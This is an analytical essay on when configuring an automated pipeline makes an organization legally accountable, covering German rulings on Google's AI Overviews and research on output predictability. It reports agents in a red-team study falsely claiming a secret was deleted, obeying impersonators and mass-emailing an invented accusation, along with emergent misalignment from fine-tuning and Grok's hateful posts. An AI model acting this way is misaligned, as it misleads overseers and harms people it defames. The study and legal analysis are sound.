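# When configuring an automated pipeline makes an organization accountable for its outputs

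## What it means to configure a pipeline, and the kinds of legal responsibility

An automated pipeline is a chain of software steps that takes in material and then publishes, ranks or sends something, or takes some other action, without a person deciding each item. Search engines use pipelines to answer queries, social networks use them to order feeds, and some news sites now use them to write the news. Configuring a pipeline means choosing how it works: its sources, its model and how that model is trained, its written instructions, ranking goal, filters and permissions, and how much of its output a person checks. People make these choices once or revisit them now and then, and the software applies them to every item afterwards, including the many that nobody at the organization will read.

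*AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes outlets in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through tools and accounts) report, write and edit, with varying amounts of human review. Ryan Merket, founder of the American site RuntimeWire, gave its system a transcript from the Black Hat security conference, and about six minutes later the site published a story.

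Suppose a story like that contains a false sentence that ruins somebody's business. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*, an AI system is property under current law. It has no duties and cannot be sued. Either a person or an organization is held responsible for the sentence, or the injured party bears the loss. Attribution is the legal step that treats an output as the act or statement of a particular person or organization. It is difficult here because the organization's people made many choices about the pipeline but did not choose the sentence.

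### The stages of a pipeline

Configuring a pipeline starts with choosing its *sources*. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) documents a small pipeline that looks for story ideas about AI and journalism. Its builders chose the keywords and a daily schedule. Google Alerts, a service that reports new web pages on chosen terms, supplies the matching pages, so software determines which articles match and therefore whose claims enter the system. Once a day, one module collects the text of each page. Another sends that text, with a written prompt, to an OpenAI model, which returns a name, a description, key details and a newsworthiness score from 1 to 5 for each item it finds. A last module writes the results into a spreadsheet, which a reporter reads. If the builders connected that module to a website instead, the earlier steps could run unchanged and the model's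 output would reach the public without human review.

The choice of *model and training* matters because models differ in how often they invent things. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small language models on searching documents for investigative journalism and found substantial differences. It concludes that picking a model is an editorial decision as well as a technical one, because it reflects a newsroom's standards of verification. Whoever selects a model accepts the tendencies its training produced, though neither they nor the model's trainers choose the words of a given answer.

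*Written instructions* specify what the model should produce, in what form, and what it should look for. The person who writes them decides what "newsworthy" should mean, but the model may not apply that meaning to each article as the writer intended. In the news-discovery project, models on average gave higher scores than human annotators did.

When a pipeline ranks other people's material, the important settings are its *ranking goal and filters*. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the usual sequence on social networks. Moderation software first removes or flags items that break the platform's rules, ranking software scores the rest, and a re-ranking step adjusts for how the items relate to one another. The platform writes the rules and names the categories, such as clickbait or fake accounts, and the software estimates whether a given post belongs in one.

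The social network X has published the code of its For You feed, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* in January 2026. The feed draws on posts from accounts the reader follows and from other accounts. A model predicts how likely the reader is to engage with each post, and the final score is a weighted mix of those predictions. X's engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. People at X still choose to predict engagement and decide how to combine the predictions, but the model learns what makes a post relevant to a particular reader.

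*Release review* is a check by a person before an output is published or an action takes effect. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that journalists at Reuters verify all AI-generated content before publication and that the BBC also requires human review. Other organizations skip this review for some outputs, and it is hardly practical for a chatbot that answers readers directly. For such chatbots, Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) instead suggests clear safeguards in the design, training on verified material, and regular monitoring by the editorial team. The organization then checks the system before launch and samples its answers afterwards, but nobody reads each answer before it goes out.

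*Publication* also involves choices about where the output appears, under whose name, and with what label or links. So does *complaint handling*. A judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), a first-instance ruling of 28 May 2026 in preliminary proceedings, records how Google handled one complaint. On 2 February, lawyers for a German publishing house wrote to Google about a false statement in an AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown with Google's search results. The same day they received an email directing them to an online form, because Google could not process a complaint sent to that address. They filed the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced much the same text. Whoever designs a complaint process decides where complaints arrive, who reads them, and whether anyone can correct a text that the software writes afresh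 for each search.

The last stage, setting *permissions to act*, leaves more to the software than any other. An AI agent needs accounts and tools, and someone must decide whether it may use them without asking. Mukherjee and Chang cite OpenAI's developer documentation, which describes configurable approval policies up to fully autonomous execution. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that the human user sets the goal and the agent determines the means, which can include recruiting other AI systems and making payments.

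### Who makes the choices

One organization rarely makes all these decisions. A developer builds the model or system. A modifier changes a model or system that someone else built, for example by further training. A deployer puts the system to use under its own authority, and a user types the query or gives the agent its task. The output also affects a person who had no part in producing it.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) distinguishes firms that fine-tune a model for a task from firms that build an unaltered model into a product. The second kind of firm still configures a great deal, because it writes the instructions and designs the screen on which people see the output.

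The term "deployer" can confuse readers because its meaning varies between sources. Reed and colleagues use it for the intermediate firm that adapts a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, and the developer is a "provider", according to the definitions on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator.

One firm can hold several roles. Google developed the AI behind its Overviews and also deploys it. A bank that licenses a model, trains it further on its own documents and puts it on its website is both a modifier and a deployer. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 83*, an operator with more than one role must fulfil all the duties of each. Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain* gives the example of an organization that first modifies a system and then uses it.

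Roles matter to the law mostly because each comes with different knowledge. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limitations and typical failures of their models but not how customers will use them. The intermediate firms that adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. Those who use the finished system understand their own purposes best but may never hear about a weakness that a developer or intermediary found. Because no party knows all of this, putting the whole burden on one will sometimes make it liable for things it could neither know nor control, while judging each only by what it knew may leave no one liable.

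### Direct and secondary responsibility

An organization is directly responsible for its own acts and statements. It is secondarily responsible when someone else commits the wrong and the organization helped, had the power to prevent it, or employs the wrongdoer. Intermediary protections, which spare those who carry other people's content from some or all liability for it, depend on a similar distinction. US defamation law has a similar distinction between publishers and distributors.

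German law distinguishes direct interferers from indirect ones (*mittelbare Störer*). According to the Munich judgment, a direct interferer causes the infringement by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to someone else's. Vetrugno (2026) explains that courts have long treated conventional search engines as indirect interferers, whereas the Munich court treated Google as a direct one. As an indirect interferer, a conventional search engine has to act only after a specific notice of an obvious infringement.

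Secondary responsibility fits automated output badly because it requires another wrongdoer, and software cannot be one. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a non-binding legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker, who sat on its expert group, summarizes the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongful use of AI, as for any other wrong at work. But no one can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself, because it is not a legal person. An organization also cannot hand over some of its duties. An NHS trust, for example, cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a defect in a developer's tool.

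Mukherjee and Chang think this leaves a gap. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request is too general to count as copying, the user did not contribute to the copying in the legal sense because they did not know about it, and they could not supervise the agents. By contrast, the English statement, as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), describes it as "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Mukherjee and Chang's example is based on US copyright law, while the English statement leaves out intellectual property and relies largely on negligence, which covers carelessness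 in general and does not require an act of copying.

### Fault

Legal rules also differ in the state of mind they require. Strict liability, which requires neither carelessness nor intent, is the usual basis for claims over defective products. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the revised EU Product Liability Directive extends it to software. In English law, however, according to Whittaker, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the point.

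Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the organization owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused foreseeable harm. No person wrote the false sentence, but Freshfields reports the statement's view that in many cases the carelessness may lie in the human decisions about design, testing and deployment. The injured person would therefore use the pipeline's configuration as evidence that the organization was negligent.

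Intent is the hardest basis for liability to prove. Under English law, a chatbot's falsehood amounts to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. US securities fraud similarly requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* explains that in US defamation law, negligence can be enough when the victim is a private person, but a public figure must show that the publisher knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded the truth.

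### Remedies

Saying that a company is "liable" can refer to several legal consequences, each with its own conditions. A court can order the company to stop the conduct at issue or to pay damages to the injured person, and a regulator or public prosecutor may be able to obtain a fine.

The difference between the first two is clearest in German law. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a person who "intentionally or negligently" injures another's rights owes damages. Section 1004, which Stanford's *WILMap Germany* lists as the basis for injunctions against intermediaries, doesn't require intent or negligence. An organization that took every reasonable precaution may therefore owe no damages but still have to take the text down. The Munich order against Google is an injunction of this kind. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, as a penalty for disobeying the court rather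 than as damages. The publishing house did not ask for damages, so the ruling leaves open whether Google would owe any.

A court can also order a defendant to stop without awarding damages. The politician Renate Künast sued Meta in Frankfurt and won at first instance. On appeal, Heuking (2026) reports, she obtained an order to stop but no damages. The Federal Court of Justice stayed the case in February 2025 to await a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice. The rules on remedies can also change. Indirect interferers in Germany traditionally faced only orders to remove and desist, and only if they had breached a reasonable duty. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability of hosting providers under copyright law* describes how the Federal Court of Justice later introduced full liability for hosting providers in copyright cases.

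A law can impose fines without giving victims a remedy. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, signed in June 2025, allows fines of up to $200,000 per violation for certain intentional abuses of AI. According to The Daily Record, only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives injured people no right to sue.

### The question for each choice

An organization's legal responsibility depends on whether its choices in configuring a pipeline make the output its own or only create a duty to take care. If a false sentence in the output is the organization's own statement, it can be ordered to stop however carefully it configured the pipeline, and care matters only where a rule on damages or fines requires fault. If the organization only owed a duty of care, it is not liable if it was careful.

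The Munich court reasoned partly from control: Google introduced the AI, and only Google can influence its algorithms. Alone, that reason would cover nearly every pipeline, since somebody always configures it, but the court also gave others. Reed and colleagues note that a firm that appoints a human agent or runs a machine is not responsible for everything that goes wrong. Its responsibility depends on what it could foresee and what precautions it took. The English statement takes a middle position, at least for defamation, where it applies a test of "participation or authorisation" that Mishcon de Reya highlights in *AI and liability*. Under that approach, a business that uses AI to publish content will most likely be held responsible as a commercial publisher, whoever built the model.

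The four bodies of law start from different places, so the same setting can be decisive in one and almost irrelevant in another.

| Body of law | What it asks first | Choices that bear most on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation and other tort law | Did the organization make or publish the statement itself, or did it owe the injured person a duty of care? | Instructions, release review, complaint handling |
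| Product liability | Is the system a product, and was it defective? | Model, training, filters and other safeguards |
| Securities law | Who had ultimate authority over what the statement says and whether it goes out? | Final say over wording and release |
| Editorial-responsibility law | Who has effective control over what appears and how it is arranged? | Sources, ranking goal, layout |

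## How far settings determine what a system produces

Whether an organization controlled an output, or could have foreseen it, depends on whether the people who set up the system know what it will do. Researchers have tested this for instructions and training and, less thoroughly, for agents. The answer for a particular output differs from the answer for outputs in general.

### Why one query can give different answers

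A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. Suppose that after "The company was" the model gives "founded" a probability of 0.6 and "fined" a probability of 0.03. Most readers will then read about the company's founding, but about three in a hundred will read about a fine. Because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, it may go on to add an amount and a reason for the fine.

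The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. If the model gives a token the score *z*, the token's probability is exp(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens, where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens. At the limit of zero, the software always picks the top one, so the same input should give the same answer, but somebody still has to run the query to learn what it is. In a search product, the retrieved pages can also change. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the Munich court saw a continuing risk after Google's false statements had disappeared, because nothing stopped the software from generating them again.

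A configurer may be unable to predict a given output and still be able to predict accurately the rate of errors over many outputs. If a pipeline makes a false accusation in 2% of its answers about companies, and each answer is independent of the rest, nobody can say which answers will be false. But in 10,000 answers the operator should expect about 200 false accusations, and will usually get between 170 and 230. Even in 100 answers, the chance of at least one is 87%. The configurer may also be able to predict the kind of error, for example that the system tends to confuse companies with similar names.

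In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked a model each test question 100 times to measure how often it answered badly. This count predicts later behaviour only if later use resembles the test.

### Instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when users tag it. Its system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. According to xAI, changes to these instructions led to offensive posts twice in 2025.

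The first change to Grok's prompt came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got a reply that did not mention baseball. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification". It said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised more checks and public access to the prompts.

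The July episode is harder to attribute to one instruction. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a different change, a code update late on July 7 that brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the system one by one and comparing the results, and traced the posts to three lines: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and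 keep things engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

The May instruction named a topic, so its author could expect that topic to come up, though not in answers about baseball. Two of the three July lines would look harmless in most chatbots. They did damage because xAI had also chosen to have Grok answer posts on a network where some users are extremists. If a system copies the tone of the posts it answers, and some of those posts are hateful, hateful replies are a predictable kind of error, even though no engineer could have predicted their exact wording. xAI could have tested the updated system before release with the same experiments that located the three lines in a few days. All this relies on xAI's account of the cause, which leaves out the "politically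 incorrect" instruction that the company had published only days earlier.

### Training: narrow examples, broad effects

A modifier who fine-tunes a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, has even less information for predicting its behaviour than someone writing instructions, because the resulting behaviour may not appear in the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

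Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not after training on the correct ones, so the content of the answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse the effect in this case, reducing the misalignment score to 0.1%.

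An organization can dilute bad training data with good data, or follow it with good data, and still miss misalignment when it tests the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, with only 20% insecure code in training. A company that had run only the standard test would have believed, on apparently good evidence, that its model was safe.

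Inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned through insecure code produced sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

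More recent work suggests that the effect is partly predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared 822 test prompts with the fine-tuning data, using the model's internal activations from before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the centre of the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. For the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Li and colleagues report the result for whichever layer of each model gave the best correlation, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after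 it. These methods indicate where bad answers are likely, but not how those answers will be worded.

How much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour depends heavily on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and model size did not explain the differences. Twelve of the datasets had matched controls with the same prompts but good answers, and the controls scored near zero. Qwen's low score may reflect the method more than the model, since the fine-tuning technique left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. The kind of bad behaviour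 varied too. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. An organization that modifies a model therefore can't safely assume that a rate measured on a different model applies to its own.

The rates also vary with how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers under different rules and with different AI judges, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were judged misaligned. A company that relies on a test result in court should expect questions about who judged the answers and what threshold was used.

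### Measured errors: Google's AI Overviews

Press reports often say that Google's AI Overviews answer about 91% of queries correctly but that 56% of the correct answers cannot be verified from the linked pages. Both figures come from Oumi, an AI start-up that did the analysis at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is the company's own account.

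Oumi took its queries from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Its software ran them as Google searches and saved each overview with the passages it cited. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether each overview's answer was correct, and its own model to check whether the cited passages supported each claim. It ran the test in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model generated the overviews, and again in early 2026 with Gemini 3. Each percentage below is a share of all the overviews in its row.

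| Overviews assessed | Correct | Correct, all claims supported | Correct, at least one claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, 1,609 queries | 91% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2, 158 queries | 89% | 52% | 37% |
| Gemini 3, the same 158 queries | 94% | 38% | 56% |

The 91% comes from the large sample. In that sample, 842 of the 1,472 correct overviews (57%) had an unsupported claim, so the usual figure is about right. But The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, and it seems to have taken those numbers from the small sample, where they are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. "Cannot be verified" is also too strong. The New York Times wording in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* is that the linked websites "did not completely support" the information, and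 the unsupported claim may be a side detail when the answer itself is well sourced.

A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on Google's own corrected version, which addresses the errors but not the mismatch with real searches. Oumi also sells tools for building models like its judge, and it reports checking that judge by hand on only 25 of the accurate overviews.

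Even so, if an outside firm can estimate these rates by automating a browser, Google can certainly estimate them. After the model changed, wrong answers on the same 158 queries fell from 11% to 6%, while correct answers with unsupported claims became more common. The choice of model therefore altered the mix of errors in a way that a test could detect. Because the queries were quiz questions, the figures don't measure how often an overview falsely accuses a business of fraud. Measuring that would require testing searches that pair company names with words like "scam".

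### Agents

The evidence is thinner for agents, whose outputs include actions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging, with either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 as the model. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines, and they could edit their own instructions.

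Several agents did what strangers asked. One gave a list of 124 email records to someone who was not its owner. Another refused a request for a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. Reports of success were unreliable. An agent that was supposed to delete a secret disabled its owner's email program and announced that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it to spread an invented accusation against a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and beyond. Other attacks failed, including more than 14 variations on fake system commands.

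Some of these failures resulted from particular settings. When a researcher took the owner's display name in an existing chat channel, the agent checked the user ID and did not comply. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where the agent accepted orders to delete its files. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which would partly fix the problem on that chat platform.

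The study shows that an agent with an open inbox and a mailing list may send out a stranger's lie. It was not meant to estimate how often agents fail, and because its participants were attacking early prototypes, their success rate would not give a failure rate for ordinary use. A deployer would have to test its own system to learn how often an agent would send out such a lie with a different model, narrower permissions and ordinary correspondents.

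## When machine-written text counts as the organization's own statement

German courts have dealt with phrases produced by Google's software since at least 2010 and have developed unusually detailed reasoning about whose statements those phrases are. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest civil court, ruled on search suggestions in 2013 and on search results in 2018, but neither case involved generated prose. In 2026, regional courts in Munich and Berlin ruled on Google's AI Overviews four days apart and described the same product in nearly opposite ways.

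### Interferers and adopted content

A person or company whose reputation suffers from a false statement can ask a German court to order the *Störer* ("interferer" or "disturber") to stop. In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the BGH defined an interferer as anyone who has brought about the interference or whose conduct gives reason to fear one. Fault is irrelevant, and the defendant need not have known the facts that made the statement unlawful. The order concerns future conduct, and a falsehood does as much harm if the company that keeps publishing it is careful. The rule comes from section 1004 of the Civil Code, a property-law provision that courts apply by analogy to reputation.

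An organization becomes a direct interferer through its own content, which includes content that someone else wrote and the organization adopted (*Zu-eigen-Machen*, literally "making it one's own"). According to the BGH (2018), an organization adopts content when it has visibly accepted responsibility for what appears on its site. Courts judge this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, and should be cautious about finding that an organization identifies with other people's words. So adoption depends mostly on how the page, which the organization designs, looks to its readers.

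### Suggestions and search results

In May 2010 the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics noticed that Google's autocomplete, which proposes search terms as the user types, added "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) to his name. He said he had no connection with either and that no search result indicated one. The Cologne courts dismissed his claim. The appeal court took the suggestions to mean only that other people had searched for these words or that the words appeared on linked pages, which was true.

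The BGH, by contrast, found that an average user would understand the two words to mean that something linked the man to fraud. Google designs the function to offer useful suggestions, based on what earlier users searched for most often, and users expect the words to be connected in substance, or at least think it possible. Google's goal for the software therefore helped give the words a damaging meaning.

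The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's program, not a third party, had analysed what users did and formed the combinations. The protection for services that store or transmit other people's information therefore did not apply. Stanford's WILMap summary, *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, describes Google in this ruling as "a creator of content".

That did not make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. The BGH held that developing and using the software was a legitimate business, and that defamatory combinations arose only when users searched in a certain way. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, Google was to blame only if it had failed to take adequate precautions. It generally did not have to check suggestions in advance, but it became responsible once it knew of a violation, and after a notice it had to prevent similar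 ones. The BGH sent the case back to the Cologne appeal court for a new decision. So under this ruling, even when a text is an organization's own content, a court can issue an order against the organization only if it has breached a duty to check.

The claimants in the 2018 case objected to pages on which other people insulted them over their role in an internet forum. They wanted Google to stop listing the pages, install a filter and pay compensation. The BGH rejected all three demands. Google's programs crawl the web and build an index automatically, but the pages remain other people's content, and Google does not adopt it as its own by listing the pages. Google therefore had only an indirect interferer's duty to act when notified of an obvious violation. The court's examples include child pornography, incitement to violence and an obvious mix-up of two people.

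The court had practical reasons for making the duty so light. A search engine usually has no legal relationship with the author of a page, so it can't hear both sides of a complaint. If it removed pages whenever it was in doubt, lawful pages would become almost impossible to find, including the parts nobody had complained about.

### The Munich judgment

The judgment of Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) concerned Google's AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 January 2026, a search for the name with that word produced an overview that began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. A second search six days later produced a similar text. Between them, the overviews said that the publisher lured customers into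 subscription traps, often changed its name and web addresses, and demanded money from people who had already paid. Both cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publisher.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information in response to searches, which would make it an indirect interferer at most. It also said the publisher had not pointed to an obvious violation.

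The court began with the overview's wording and structure. The text affirmed the search in its first word, summarized the accusations, listed the features of the supposed scam under a separate heading, and ended with advice for readers. The linked pages were not organized this way. The court concluded that the AI had evaluated the results and that Google was presenting the evaluation in its own words.

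It gave most weight to claims that appeared in none of the sources. No linked page connected the publisher with the other companies or said that it had switched between their names, so Google could hardly have been passing on someone else's claims.

The court's point that Google alone influences the algorithms is weak by itself, because it also applies to ordinary search results, which the BGH did not regard as Google's content in 2018. The point is more persuasive combined with the new wording, because the algorithms now write sentences as well as select pages.

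The Munich judges also explained why Google should not benefit from the light duty of 2018. They reasoned that Google can't easily find out whether a stranger's web page is true, but it can compare its own overview with the pages behind it, if necessary through control mechanisms. Oumi's test shows that software can make this comparison, but a filter as strict as Oumi's would block a great many harmless answers. The court also considered overviews dispensable, unlike search engines, because lists of links already make the web usable. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it did not substantiate this.

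The court distinguished the autocomplete ruling more briefly, on the ground that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the overview writes an answer and presents it to the user.

Google's best argument was that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary is based on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check. But German courts already hold publishers liable for a front-page headline or an online teaser that makes sense by itself, even if reading further would correct it. The overview was also complete in itself, and it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The heading "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI) and a menu with further explanations were evidently not enough. The judgment leaves some room to argue that a prominent warning would change how users read the text, though the court doubted that the feature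 would be much use if people had to open every link to verify it.

Finally, the judges considered what would happen to the publisher if Google were only an indirect interferer. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had not made the statement, and Google would not have to act unless the falsehood was obvious. A company harmed by a false statement that took some investigation to disprove could then have nobody to sue. This argument is strong for invented claims but weaker for an accurate summary of a defamatory page, since the victim can still sue the page's author.

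### From attribution to an order

Even after attributing the overviews to Google, the court had to decide whether each claim in them was unlawful. German law treats facts and opinions differently, and someone who states a damaging fact must prove it. Google relied on bad customer reviews, but the court held that reviews by unknown users proved nothing, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. Google also could not argue that it was merely passing the reviews on. It had at least adopted their content by using them to write statements that did not appear in them word for word.

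The sentence calling the publisher's practices dubious was an opinion, which German law protects more generously than statements of fact. Google still lost on it, mainly because the opinion depended on a false claim, the supposed link with the other companies. Awkwardly for operators of such systems, the court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, even though it treated the sentence as Google's own for the purpose of liability. It reasoned that an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express any person's conviction, and that offering AI search was primarily a business activity.

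Two of the publisher's claims failed. The first was about the statement that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publisher had offered no evidence that it was false. The second was about the accusation that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that statement. At most, readers might infer it, and a court can forbid an implied statement only if it is factual and readers unavoidably infer it.

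In paragraph 45, the court also leaves open whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. It did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The court did say that such a duty should not be limited to obvious violations.

That paragraph matters because without a notice requirement, a company could face a court order over a sentence it had never heard of, however good its safeguards. With one, the law would be close to the autocomplete ruling, under which the text is the company's own content but the company breaches its duty only if it fails to act on a complaint. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search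 engines in practice than attribution. That is probably right for a company that receives few complaints. Under either rule, a company runs a legal risk if it takes three weeks to answer a complaint form with a request for more information.

### The Berlin judgment

LG Berlin II (2026), also a first-instance court in interim proceedings, ruled on 1 June. The applicant, part of a perfume group, was authorized to enforce several EU trademarks. When users asked Google to name "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins, or imitations) of a branded perfume, the AI overview listed suppliers and linked to their websites. For some searches, Google placed advertisements for branded perfumes and imitations directly above the overview. The applicant argued that the answers were Google's own because Google had developed and trained the AI, decided which websites to index and determined how the answers looked. The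 court refused to grant an injunction.

The owner of an EU trademark can act only against someone who "uses" the mark. Following the EU's Court of Justice, the Berlin court required active conduct, control over the use, and use of the mark in the defendant's own commercial communication. In 2010 the Court of Justice had held that Google does not itself use a trademark when it lets advertisers book the mark as a keyword, even though it earns money from this.

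The Berlin court found neither control nor commercial communication. An attentive user would not connect Google's search service with the perfumes in the results. Google also did not have a determining influence on the content of an answer. That content depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query, according to patterns the AI had recognized. The court saw no indication that Google favoured its advertisers' websites. The advertisements above the overview did not change the court's conclusion, because they were not part of the text. A separate claim under unfair competition law failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors.

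### How much trademark law explains

Trademark law is enough to explain why Google won in Berlin. If a magazine writes that a cheap perfume smells like a famous one, the sentence is the magazine's own statement. But the magazine probably does not "use" the mark, because it is not promoting its own goods or services under the famous name. Similarly, Google could have won even if the list of imitations was its own statement.

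But the Berlin court also found that Google does not present the texts as its own content, adopt them or visibly take responsibility for them. This is essentially the adoption test that the BGH applies in reputation cases. The Berlin judges held that users would recognize an overview as a new format for search results even without a disclaimer or an express reference to its sources, while the Munich judges held that users take it as a complete answer that they have no reason to check. Neither judgment cites a survey of users.

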